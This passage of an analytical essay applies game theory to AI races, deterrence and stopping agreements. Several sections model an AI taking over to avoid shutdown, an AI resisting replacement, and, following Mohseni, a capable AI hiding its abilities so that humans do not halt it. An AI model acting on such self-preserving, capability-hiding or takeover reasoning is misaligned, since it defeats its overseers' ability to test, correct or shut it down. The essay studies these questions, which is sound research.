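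Governments will act on what they believe about these questions. Elsewhere in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller points out that stability depends on leaders' beliefs about AGI, so a rival's fear that a disarming strike was near could provoke a war even if such a strike were technically impossible. Beliefs also affect whether a government breaks a stop. Suppose p = 5% and a perfectly patient government could not count on its rival noticing a breakout in time. It would cheat if it thought victory was 80% likely to be final, even if the true figure were 20%.

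## Superintelligence as a third player

A government that breaks a stop to win permanently assumes that it will be the winner. Grace questioned this assumption in a 2023 essay for Time. In an ordinary arms race one side can, in theory, get ahead and win, but "with AI, the winner may be advanced AI itself", in which case rushing can be the losing move. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) lists several ways a race to superintelligence could end. In the fastest and least controlled race, developers find their systems increasingly hard to control until the AI wins. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls this outcome a loss for all humanity, possibly far worse than the familiar dangers of losing an arms race or provoking a nuclear war.

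*AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) compares the racers to cities that each haul in a wooden horse before their enemies can get one. Nobody knows whether a horse holds treasure or enemy agents. Other cities hauling in horses does not show that it is wise to do so, just as people racing to build AI does not show that racing serves their interests.

The comparison leaves out the shared danger in the basic model. An uncontrolled superintelligence would harm everyone, but a city that leaves its own horse outside is safe from the agents in its neighbour's horse. Suppose that each horse independently has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and that winning, losing and doom are worth 10, −10 and −90 as before. If its rival hauls, a city can expect −8 from leaving its own horse outside and about −16 from hauling too, so it should stop whatever its rival does. If all the cities shared one wall,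 the payoffs would be those of the basic model, −26 for stopping and −18 for hauling, and hauling would be the best reply. Grace's essay for Time has an image that fits the shared danger better, in which a crowd is on thin ice with riches on the far shore and one person's sprint could drown them all.

### Chance, or an agent that moves last

In the basic model, once someone builds superintelligence, doom follows with probability p, whatever anyone does next. The model treats superintelligence as what game theorists call "nature", a source of chance with no payoffs. This is the simplest approach, but it cannot show whether threats or offers would change what the system does.

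Another approach makes the superintelligence a player that exists only if A or B builds it. It moves last and chooses either to comply with its builder or take over. Solving the game means working backwards, finding the superintelligence's best choice first and then the best choices for A and B, who anticipate it.

Suppose a successful takeover is worth 100 to the AI, a failed one is worth 0 because humans shut it down, and compliance is worth 40. The AI attempts a takeover if its chance of success is above 40%. Humans can raise this threshold with an offer or a threat. If they let the AI pursue more of its own goals, so that compliance is worth 60, the threshold rises to 60%. If they leave compliance at 40 but can make a failed takeover worth −100 to the AI, it rises to 70%.

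If the AI is certain to succeed in taking over, the threat has no effect, because humans will never be able to carry it out. An offer would have to be worth 100, as much as the AI could take for itself. The AI's choice therefore depends only on its preferences. Some superintelligences would comply even though they could take over, for instance because they want what their builder wants, and others would not. A builder who can't tell in advance which kind they will get faces a probability p that the AI will prefer to take over.

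A and B then have the same four payoffs as in the basic model, so p* and the equilibria don't change. But the agent model implies that better methods of shaping and checking an AI's preferences would reduce p, while better ways of punishing a failed takeover would not.

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, derives a motive for takeover from the risk of shutdown. An AI earns a reward of 1 in every round in which it is running, and in each round there is a fixed chance that humans will turn it off for good. It can remove that risk by taking over, which always succeeds but carries a one-off penalty, deducted from its reward. Suppose the chance of shutdown is 1% a round and the AI gives each round 99% of the weight of the one before. Compliance is then worth about 50 and takeover 99 minus the penalty, so the AI takes over if the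 penalty is below about 49. A less patient AI gains less from takeover, and one that gave each round less than about 91% of the weight of the one before would comply even if there were no penalty, because takeover uses up one round.

Saklakov concludes that no peaceful equilibrium is stable if the AI would lose nothing by taking over. Either the AI attacks, or humans foresee this and shut it down first. However, the AI in this model wants only security. If it believed a promise that humans would never shut it down, compliance would be worth 100 and takeover at most 99, so it would comply even if it were certain to win. The promise may not be enough if takeover also brings the AI something else of value. If control of the world's resources raised its reward by a tenth, takeover would be worth about 109 minus whatever the AI lost by taking over, and the promise would prevent a takeover only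 if that loss were more than about 9.

### An AI that could still lose

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) consider what they call moderate-power AIs, which might defeat humanity but might also be defeated. They treat all humans as one player and all AIs as another. Each side can either ignore the other or attack it, which means trying to destroy or permanently disempower it. In each cell below, the humans' payoff comes first.

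| | AIs ignore | AIs attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans ignore** | 3,000, 3,000 | 0, 5,000 |
| **Humans attack** | 5,000, 0 | 1,000, 1,000 |

Humans and AIs face a prisoner's dilemma. Salib and Goldstein explain the human side by the incentives of AI companies. A company that owns an AI whose goals overlap with its own by 40% would gain by replacing it with one whose goals overlap by 80%, and the law allows this. The AI cannot achieve its goals if it is replaced, so it has a reason to resist. The threat of punishment would do little to deter it, because it already expects to be shut down.

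Salib and Goldstein chose these payoffs to illustrate the problem. They accept that a stag hunt or chicken could also describe it, and they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape. As in the earlier example of two states and a weapon, the game would be a stag hunt from the start if attacking either side would destroy enough of what the attacker hoped to seize.

Salib and Goldstein argue that giving AIs a right not to be shut down would be a fragile remedy. Suppose the right transfers 1,500 from humans to AIs when humans exploit AIs that obey them. Humans then get 3,500, more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AIs alone, and the AIs get 1,500, more than the 1,000 they would get from a war. But if attacking a passive opponent were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no transfer could work, because humans would need to keep at least 3,000 and AIs would need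 at least 1,000, a total of 4,000. The AIs would also have reason to doubt that humans would keep honouring a right that reduced their payoff so much.

Salib and Goldstein propose instead that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue. A mutual promise not to attack would be worthless, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. But courts can enforce small exchanges, such as trading computing time for a new vaccine. If each exchange is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 of them are worth 5,001 to each side, slightly more than a successful attack, so the game becomes a stag hunt.

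If the sides expect 1,667 exchanges, peace is only just an equilibrium. To keep the peace, a side would have to be 99.9% confident that the other would not attack. The required confidence falls to 50% if they expect 2,000 exchanges and to 9% if they expect 5,000. Salib and Goldstein's claim that risk dominance favours cooperation is therefore correct only if the sides expect trade to continue well past the point where it first beats an attack.

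They also leave out discounting and suggest that including it would generally just mean more exchanges are needed. But if a player is impatient enough, no number of exchanges will do. If a player gives each exchange a weight of δ relative to the one before, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − δ), which is above 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. With one exchange a day, the player must value benefits a year from now at no less than about 80% of the same benefits today, which is not very demanding. With one exchange a month, the figure is over 99%.

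More importantly, the model also assumes that a player that attacks ends up with a total of 5,000 however much it has already earned, as if the attack erased its gains from earlier trade. A real attacker would probably keep most of those gains. It would then compare the 5,000 only with the value of future trade, and would attack once it expected fewer than 1,667 further exchanges. An AI that was quickly learning to do without humans might expect so few.

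Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would make no difference with a high-power AI, which could reliably overpower humanity and needs nothing from it. In that case, they write, "we are dead either way". They also accept that a moderate-power AI might use its rights to grow rich and become a high-power one. To prevent this, they suggest forbidding AIs from improving themselves without human oversight and requiring them to disclose how they use computing power. Humans could also maintain ways to make an attack harmful to the AI, such as an imperfect off-switch or a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency.

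Salib and Goldstein expect AI rights, where they have any effect, to reduce the danger more often than they increase it, because without rights a war with moderately powerful AIs is practically certain. This argument relies on the game being a prisoner's dilemma. If peace were already an equilibrium without rights, letting AIs accumulate wealth could do more harm than good.

*The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) also considers an assurance game between humans and AI, but argues that present AI development does not meet the conditions for cooperation because developers cannot read an AI's goals, AIs have no reason to believe that humans are looking after their welfare, and AIs have no way to respond when humans break their promises.

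### Why a future winner cannot bind itself

War is wasteful, so both sides can usually find a division of resources they prefer to fighting. In an example from Salib and Goldstein, a war between humans and an AI would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Each side expects 40% from the war, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives each more than 40%. If the AI's chance of winning rises to 90%, it expects 72% from a war and humans expect 8%. A peaceful deal could then leave humans with between 8% and 28%. If the AI is certain to win and the war destroys nothing, it has no reason to leave humans anything.

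*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) argues that trade can protect humans from an indifferent AI only while they have leverage, meaning that the AI depends on something they supply or that they can harm its interests. Suppose AI makes resources five times as productive, so that people need only 20% of the total to live as well as they did before AI. An indifferent AI will leave them more than that only if losing their cooperation would reduce its output by more than 20%. If it no longer needs them, they must be able to destroy more than 20% of what it could produce. As the AI becomes more productive, the same amount of damage is a smaller share of its output.

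Salib and Goldstein think trade could continue even after AIs surpass humans at every task, because an AI might do better to pay humans to maintain its servers than to spend its own time on them. This is the principle of *comparative advantage*. Mohseni replies that the principle shows only that human work adds something, and that people could still need more land, food and energy than their work was worth to the AI. Horses could still pull ploughs after tractors arrived, but the number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half. Salib and Goldstein make an exception for an AI whose main constraint is a resource that people need to live, such as energy.

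An AI that needs humans now but will not need them later can promise to keep treating them well, but they may have no reason to believe it. Suppose humans can halt its development at a point where they and the AI each get 50. If development continues, there will be 1,000 to share, but the AI will be able to dictate the terms and will give humans 10. Both sides would prefer a split of 100 for humans and 900 for the AI to a halt. The AI can promise this split now, but once it can dictate the terms, it will get 900 by keeping the promise and 990 by breaking it, with no penalty. Humans foresee this and halt development, so each side gets only 50. The same commitment problem can drive a declining state to war.

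An outside enforcer could hold the AI to its promise only by being stronger than the AI, in which case the AI would not be a permanent winner. If the enforcer were another AI, its own preferences would decide whether it protected humans. The AI could also let humans change its preferences so that it wanted to keep the promise, and let them verify the change. But this requires solving alignment, the problem the promise was supposed to avoid. Mohseni recommends building any devices for binding AIs while humans can still halt development, since a later bargain would reflect the AI's greater power.

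Humans may struggle to know when to halt. In Mohseni's model, humans would stop an AI they knew to be highly capable, so even an aligned AI may hide its ability if it values continuing. When an AI loses little by hiding its ability and the hiding is hard to detect, every highly capable AI does it, and humans learn nothing from capability tests.

An AI that doesn't need humans might also have no reason to harm them. Mohseni accepts that people would keep what they had before if the AI could get everything it wanted without using their resources. An AI with modest goals could do that, but one that always had a use for more land and energy could not.

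Making an AI takeover less terrible could also encourage the two sides to race to build the AI. Suppose p is 20% and some arrangement with the AI improves the outcome of a takeover from −90 to −30. The payoff of racing alone rises from −10 to 2, which turns the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. If both sides were going to race anyway, the arrangement raises each side's payoff from −18 to −6. But if both had stopped, with a payoff of 0 each, it gives each side a reason to start racing again.

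### When takeover is certain

If the AI is sure to want to win and sure to succeed, p is 1. The player's own payoffs in the running example are then as follows.

| | Rival stops | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Player stops** | 0 | −90 |
| **Player races** | −90 | −90 |

Stopping *weakly dominates* racing, meaning that it is never worse and is better if the rival also stops. Both players stopping is a Nash equilibrium, since either player's payoff would fall from 0 to −90 if that player alone raced.

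Both players racing is also a Nash equilibrium. If its rival races, a player is doomed whatever it does, so it gains nothing by stopping. Two governments could therefore be in equilibrium while racing, even if both knew the race was fatal.

In 1975 Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter test that rules out such cases. An equilibrium is *trembling-hand perfect* if it can survive when every choice has some small chance of happening by mistake, as if a player's hand had trembled, however small that chance becomes.

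Suppose each player accidentally does the opposite of what it intends 1% of the time. If the rival intends to race, a player that races still gets −90, but one that stops expects −89.1 because the rival might stop by accident. Stopping is strictly better for any chance of error above zero, so the equilibrium in which both race fails the test. If the rival intends to stop, a player that stops expects −0.9 and one that races gets −90. The equilibrium in which both stop therefore passes, and it is the only one that does.

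Selten's test removes the bad equilibrium, in which both players race, only when p is exactly 1. When p is 99%, a player whose rival races expects −89.1 from racing and −89.2 from stopping, because racing gives it a slightly better chance of a safe victory. That advantage outweighs a sufficiently small chance of error, so both racing passes the test again. But real governments and companies make mistakes at some fixed rate and are unsure what their rivals will do. If a player thinks there is at least a 1% chance that its rival will stop, for any reason, its best choice is to stop whenever p is above about 92%.

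Small costs and benefits also matter near the limit. If building costs 1, stopping is strictly better against any rival when p is 1, as in the "suicide race" that Grace described in 2022, and this result doesn't depend on players sometimes making mistakes. If building instead brings a profit of 0.5 before the disaster, racing is strictly better against a racer, and stopping is better only if the player sees more than about a 0.6% chance that its rival will stop. A company that earns money from each step towards superintelligence is in this second position, but it would still need very little trust in its rival to stop.

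### Whose payoffs count

When p is 1 and only A and B count, the only Pareto-optimal outcome is for both to stop. Each then gets 0, while every other outcome gives both −90. The stopping equilibrium is therefore best for both players and is the only one that survives small mistakes.

Including the AI changes this result. Suppose winning is worth 100 to the AI and never existing counts as 0.

| Outcome | A | B | AI |
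|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Someone builds it and it takes over | −90 | −90 | 100 |

Neither outcome Pareto-dominates the other, because A and B prefer the first and the AI prefers the second. Both are Pareto-optimal. Pareto-optimality doesn't weigh gains against losses, so the takeover would be Pareto-optimal even if the AI gained only 1 from destroying everyone. It would not be Pareto-optimal if the AI could get the same 100 without harming humans, because that outcome would be better for A and B and no worse for the AI.

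The second table assigns a payoff of 0 to never existing, which is a substantial assumption because an AI that is never built does not exist to be worse off. In 2007 the economists Mikhail Golosov, Larry Jones and Michèle Tertilt addressed the same problem for children who might not be born, and defined two versions of Pareto efficiency. One compares two outcomes only for the people who are alive in both. The other includes everyone who could have been born and assigns a payoff to not being born. Stopping is better than a takeover under the first version, because only A and B exist in both outcomes and both prefer to stop. Neither outcome is better under the second.

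The argument for leaving out a player who does not yet exist is that stopping the race leaves nobody who could complain about not being created. The philosopher Jan Narveson defended a similar view about people in 1973, arguing that morality favours making existing people happy but is neutral about creating happy people. But if a being's own payoff never counts in the decision to create it, then even a mind's lifelong suffering is no reason not to create it. Many people think that future misery counts against creating someone even if future happiness doesn't count in favour, but that asymmetry is difficult to justify.

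Even someone who excludes the payoff of an unbuilt AI has to reconsider once the AI is built. The AI then exists whether humans shut it down or let it win, so its payoff counts in both outcomes. A takeover that was Pareto-dominated before the AI was built is now Pareto-optimal. Unlike the case for stopping before the AI exists, the case for shutting it down requires either weighing its interests against those of humans or denying that its interests matter.

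Predicting what an AI will do is separate from deciding whether its interests count. In game theory, a payoff describes what a player tends to choose, whether or not the player can feel. Salib and Goldstein base their proposal entirely on behaviour and say that it works whether or not AIs are conscious. We can therefore use the AI's payoff to predict that it will take over, and still leave that payoff out when judging the outcome. The AI's payoff also doesn't affect whether A and B can keep a stop, because the AI has no move until one of them builds it.

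### Humanity as a party without a move

Most people, like the unbuilt AI, have no choice in the game between A and B, but they will bear the consequences of the race. *Why AGI is not like climate change* gives humanity its own column in the payoff table. The numbers below rank outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

| Outcome | A | B | Humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Only A races | 4 | 1 | 2 |
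| Only B races | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The racers still face a prisoner's dilemma, even though humanity strongly prefers cooperation. A payoff can affect an equilibrium only if the player who receives it can act on it or if other players care about it.

Grace wrote in Time that most people may not care much whether Meta beats Microsoft, but researchers and investors seeking fame and fortune might. Suppose two companies value winning at 10 and losing at −10, but count a catastrophe only as the loss of their own business, which is also −10. Their p* is 50%. With p at 20%, each expects 6 from racing alone, −2 if both race and −10 if only its rival races, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Humanity, which loses 90 in a catastrophe and gains nothing from either company's victory, expects −18 if anyone races. If the companies also valued a catastrophe at −90, they would be in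 the stag hunt of the basic model.

Humanity's payoff also matters when both racers prefer racing to stopping. Suppose losing is worth only −4 and p is 2%. Each racer then expects 1.14 if both race and 0 if both stop, so racing Pareto-dominates stopping if only their payoffs count. If everyone else gains nothing from a safe victory and loses 90 from doom, humanity expects −1.8 from the race. Including humanity's payoff makes stopping together Pareto-optimal again, and the racers can no longer justify the race by saying that everyone involved prefers it.

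Benefits to bystanders can reverse this. If a safe superintelligence would be worth 2 to everyone else no matter who built it, humanity's expected payoff from the race would be 0.16, and all three parties would prefer racing to a permanent stop. The racers have an interest in believing that the public would gain this much, and the game as it stands does not require them to consult the public.

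## More racers, provocateurs and enforcers

Unlike the public, a third developer can choose whether to race or stop. Suppose five states, rather than two, could each build a superintelligence. As in the basic model, the first to finish wins, only the winner's system can cause doom, and all who race have the same chance of finishing first. A state that races while the other four stop is certain to win, as it was against a single rival. T is therefore unchanged, and p* stays at 10% however many states could race.

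Adding racers lowers each racer's expected payoff. With p at 20%, each of five racers wins a fifth of the time and expects −22.8, compared with −18 when two race. Five states are also more likely than two to include one that underestimates the danger. If each state independently has a 10% chance of putting p below its own threshold, the chance that at least one does is 19% with two states and 41% with five.

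### Trusting several rivals at once

At p = 20%, a side that stops gets 0 if all its rivals stop and −26 if any of them races. A side that races gets −26 plus 16 times its chance of finishing first, because winning is worth 20 more than losing and doom is avoided 80% of the time. If it has n rivals and each stops with probability q, independently of the others, stopping is at least as good when

26qⁿ ≥ 16 × (1 + q + … + qⁿ) / (n + 1).

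The expression after the 16 is a racer's average chance of finishing first. With one rival, the condition gives q ≥ 8/18, the 44% found earlier. With four rivals and q at 80%, the left side is 10.65 and the right side is 10.76, so 80% is slightly too low. The two sides are equal at about 80.3%.

| Number of rivals | Probability that each stops must be at least | Resulting chance that all stop |
|---|---|---|
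| 1 | 44% | 44% |
| 2 | 65% | 43% |
| 4 | 80% | 42% |
| 9 | 91% | 41% |

Adding racers hardly changes the required chance that *everyone* stops. Trust gets harder because the rivals decide independently and all of them have to stop. If the four rivals would either all stop or all race, a 24% chance of their stopping would be enough. That is lower than the chance needed with a single rival, because a side that joins a five-way race has only a one in five chance of winning.

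A treaty can make each side's commitment depend on the others' by taking effect only when everyone has signed. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) applies this condition to a pledge by AI firms to give away much of any enormous profits, so no firm risks being the only one bound. The condition removes the doubt about who will join, but not the danger that a side will sign and then cheat.

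### One racer that will never stop

If one of the five states is certain to race, the agreement among the other four collapses. With p at 20%, each of the four gets −26 if they all stay out, and any one of them can raise its payoff to −18 by racing. All four therefore race, and each gets −22.8. Since this is better than −26, they would not want even a binding agreement to stay out.

Doubt about whether a rival will race does less damage. A side that is sure three rivals will stop can stop even if it thinks there is a 56% chance that the fourth will race.

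The collapse depends on the assumption that extra racers add no danger. If each system instead has an independent 20% chance of causing doom, the world has an 80% chance of surviving one racer and a 33% chance of surviving five. The four states then get −26 each if they stay out and about −62 each if everyone races. None of them gains by joining the lone racer, so the agreement among the four holds even while it races.

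*Against racing to AGI* takes no position on what a state should do about a rival that will race whatever happens, because it argues that no real rival is like that and that states can influence rivals' choices, for instance through deterrence. The four states could also merge their projects. If all four counted a joint victory as a win and the merged project had an even chance against the fifth state, each would expect −18, which is better than racing separately.

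### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), on which many later models of AI races build, also recommends merging rival teams. In its model, several teams compete, none can stop, and one always builds the first AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum M, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster.

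A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds. Armstrong and colleagues call e *enmity*. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. In the running example, e is 0.2 because losing is a fifth of the way from winning to disaster.

When teams know nobody's capability, including their own, a team that lowers its safety level by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/M, however many teams there are. The extra danger matters only if that team wins, which has probability 1/n when there are n teams. With more teams, each is therefore less likely to suffer from its own recklessness but gains just as much from it. The equilibrium safety level is M/(en), capped at 1, which is full safety.

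When all capabilities are public, the leader has to keep its safety level low enough that the runner-up doesn't gain by overtaking. Suppose the leader's safety level is s and its lead in capability is Δ. To overtake, the runner-up has to choose a safety level just below s − Δ, which is also its expected payoff. If it stays second, its expected payoff is (1 − e)s. Overtaking is better if s is above Δ/e, so the leader's safety level can be at most Δ/e. With a lead of 0.1, the leader's safety level is 10% if e is 1 and 50% if e is 0.2.

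The next table applies the paper's formulas with M = 2.

| Enmity | Teams | Risk if teams know no capabilities | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0% | 12% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 5 | 0% | 10% | 22% |

Lower enmity reduces the risk throughout, and more teams usually increase it. The exception is in the fourth column when e is 0.2, where adding teams lowers the risk from 12% to 10%. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, but a weak team can win only if every other team is even weaker, which is less likely with five teams.

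Armstrong and colleagues emphasized the effect of information most, because in their model ignorance is never more dangerous than knowledge. But the table shows that when two teams have low enmity, knowing both teams' capabilities can be safer than knowing only one's own.

Their model leaves out luck, since the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager let the lower score win sometimes, with a probability that depends on a parameter called decisiveness. In the example they plot, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when decisiveness is below 6, and more dangerous only above 6. At 6, a lead of 0.1 in the score gives about a 65% chance of winning.

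Two states that discover they are equally capable have a strong reason to cut corners if a tiny lead decides the race. That reason weakens quickly as luck matters more. States that know only their own capability become careful more slowly as luck increases, because a weak one still sees a gamble as its best hope. The difference in risk between the two cases can also be small. For the values in this example, the formulas without luck put it at about 49% in both.

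Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built quickly to catch up. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. They use the launch of Sputnik, also in 1957, to illustrate the opposite effect, in which a public success spurs on a close rival. These cases make the mechanisms plausible but are weak evidence for the model, which is about building less safely rather than building more.

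The result is not an argument against inspecting a stop, because inspectors would check whether a rival is racing, not how capable it is. People working inside a laboratory would probably learn both, however.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a race in which the loser's carelessness matters, so overall safety is an average of the two states' safety levels. Each state benefits less from its own caution, and both are more reckless as a result. In the basic model, a dangerous loser made stopping more attractive, because a side that stayed out removed a source of danger. The states in this race always build, so they don't have that option.

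### How an outsider can start a conflict by talking

A third party can also do harm without building anything. *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2012) studies an extremist who can only make public statements. Two leaders, A and B, each choose to attack or hold back. Each has a cost of attacking, c, that the other doesn't know.

In a version with invented numbers, each leader's c is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. A leader gets 0 if both hold back, −6 if only the other attacks, 2 − c if only that leader attacks, and −c if both do. Leaders with c below 2 always attack, and those with c above 6 never do. In between, a leader has the payoffs of a stag hunt and attacks only if the other seems likely enough to attack. Without an extremist, each leader attacks if c is below about 3.3, so the chance that both hold back is 44%.

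A third player, an extremist, knows A's cost and wants A to attack and B to hold back. In equilibrium, the extremist makes a provocative statement only when A is wavering, with a cost between about 3.4 and 4.4. B hears the statement, concludes that A is about to attack, and attacks too unless B's own cost is above 6. A now sees a 60% chance that B will attack. If A's cost is 4, attacking is worth −3.2 and holding back −3.6, so A attacks. Without the statement, A would have seen a 35% chance that B would attack, and would have done better to hold back.

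The extremist lowers the chance that both leaders hold back from 44% to 36% and raises the chance that both attack from 11% to 18%. Even when the extremist stays silent, B becomes slightly more likely to attack, because B infers from the silence that A is not one of the waverers, all of whom would have held back if there had been no extremist. Baliga and Sjöström compare this to the Sherlock Holmes story in which a dog's failure to bark is a clue.

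If B alone ignored the provocation, A would still attack and B would get −6. The leaders could try to agree to ignore it together, but even a leader who planned to attack would want the other to hold back, so Aumann's objection to promises applies. A leader who doesn't respond may also look weak and lose office.

The extremist has this power only if each side wants to match the other's aggression. In a game like chicken, anything that made B more aggressive would make A back down, which is the opposite of what the extremist wants. The extremist would therefore always say whatever kept B calmest, and B would learn nothing from it. A peace campaigner in A's country can get A to back down in such a game, though this means making B more aggressive. In a stag hunt, the campaigner has no influence, because the campaigner would always say whatever kept B calmest and B would learn nothing from it.

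In the basic model, an AI race with p above 10% is a stag hunt, so a stop would be vulnerable to provocation. An official whom both governments knew to be well informed might restart the race by hinting that one of them was about to resume. In a prisoner's dilemma, the hint would make no difference because both sides would race anyway.

Baliga and Sjöström's examples include Ariel Sharon's visit to the Temple Mount in 2000 and the attacks by Pakistan-based militants on India's parliament in 2001 and on Mumbai in 2008. The attacks were much more than talk, though the model also works if provocation requires some sacrifice. The model makes a stronger assumption that the extremist knows what the leader is thinking. An extremist who misjudges this may provoke B to attack while A still holds back.

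### What a penalty has to achieve

An enforcer can make stopping an equilibrium where it otherwise would not be. With p at 5%, T is 5 and R is 0, so an outside power has to make a lone racer pay at least 5. In the running example the smallest sufficient penalty is

T − R = 10 − 100p.

The penalty needed is 8 when p is 2% and 1 when p is 9%. No penalty is needed when p is 10% or higher. The number of racers makes no difference.

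A penalty of exactly 5 leaves a side indifferent between stopping and racing alone, so it will stop only if it is certain that its rival will. A larger penalty reduces the trust it needs, and reduces it further if the penalty also applies when both sides race. The penalty would not apply in that case if the agreement lapsed once both had broken it. The table gives the assurance threshold for two sides at p = 5%.

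| Penalty | q* if only a lone racer pays | q* if every racer pays |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 100% |
| 7 | 83% | 56% |
| 9.5 | 68% | 0% |
| 14.5 | 50% | 0% |

If every racer faces a penalty above 9.5, stopping is the best choice whatever the rival does, which makes the game a harmony game. This is also true with more than two sides, because a racer gains less by joining a crowded race. But the penalty has to apply to everyone. If the enforcer can't penalize one of five states and that state races, the other four get −14 each by stopping, which is worse than the −10.2 each would get if there were no penalty and all five raced.

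Inspectors do not change T unless somebody acts on their reports. If they catch half of all racers, and those caught are penalized but continue racing, the penalty has to be at least 10. If the enforcer also shuts down the project, a penalty of 5 is enough, because the racer loses the prize too.

A reward of 5 for stopping has the same effect on the equilibrium as a penalty of 5 for racing, since only the difference between T and R matters. The knowledge-sharing pact that Stafford and Trager propose uses a reward, which has the drawback that somebody must keep providing it for as long as the stop lasts, while a penalty that deters everyone never has to be imposed.

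### The threat to disable a rival's project

No outside power can fine the United States or China, so each would have to punish the other. In Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's proposal for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the punishment is sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that AI projects are easy targets because their huge data centres are hard to hide underground, their supply chains are fragile and their laboratories have lax security.

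Let v be the chance that sabotage stops a racing side, f the chance that a side which has kept the agreement is attacked by mistake, and K the harm that an attack does. A side that keeps the agreement expects −fK. With p at 5%, one that races expects 5(1 − v) − vK. Stopping is an equilibrium when

(v − f)K ≥ 5(1 − v).

The threat's deterrent effect depends on the difference between v and f, so states must be able to tell who is racing. When v is 50%, a 30% chance of mistaken attacks (f) raises the smallest sufficient K from 5 to 12.5, and a side that isn't racing then expects to lose 3.75. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also makes stability depend on each side having enough visibility and enough capacity for sabotage. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the proposal allows for.

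David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute makes a related objection in *Refining MAIM*. Hendrycks has suggested fully automated AI research as a red line, but a state could approach it in small steps, none of which clearly justified an attack. By the time a rival was sure the state had crossed the line, there might be too little time left to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, under most projections, rivals would have months or years to respond. They add that vague red lines can still deter, since no country has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack even though the United States has never said exactly what would provoke retaliation. But an attack on a power grid is obvious once it happens, while a research project may not be, which makes the example less reassuring.

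Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, object that a state loses its programme whether it halts voluntarily or suffers sabotage, so it may as well race. In the formula, K is then 0. The objection is most persuasive for a state that has already paid for its data centres, because one that has not yet built them can still save the money by stopping. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat of sabotage would still make a determined racer spend resources on protection and avoid the riskiest methods. That would slow the race or make it safer, but it would not make stopping an equilibrium.

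Abecassis also doubts that sabotage can do more than delay a project. The Stuxnet computer worm probably affected only 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games he has seen, the two countries sabotage each other and AI development continues more slowly. But delaying a cheat can be enough to protect a stop if the other side uses the time to catch up, because a cheat gains nothing from too small a head start. Delay is much less useful once both sides are racing, as they are in the war games.

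If sabotage is too weak, states can raise K by threatening to attack other targets. Abecassis warns that this would replace a fairly stable kind of deterrence with one more likely to escalate. In a scenario from *Against racing to AGI*, defences against hacking improve until missiles are the only option left, and one state fires on a data centre because it wrongly believes its rival is training a dangerous system there. Hendrycks and Khoja say that any race to superintelligence would carry such risks, and that agreed steps of escalation would reduce them. That is a good reply to someone whose alternative is an unrestricted race, but not to someone who thinks a verified stop is possible.

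Abecassis would move the red line back to the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Both are easier to observe than research, so v would rise and f would fall. An attack would also come long before anyone was close to winning. But states would have to give up some harmless and valuable uses of AI along with the dangerous ones. *Against racing to AGI* predicts that better algorithms and hardware will eventually make large data centres unnecessary, so the line might have to move again.
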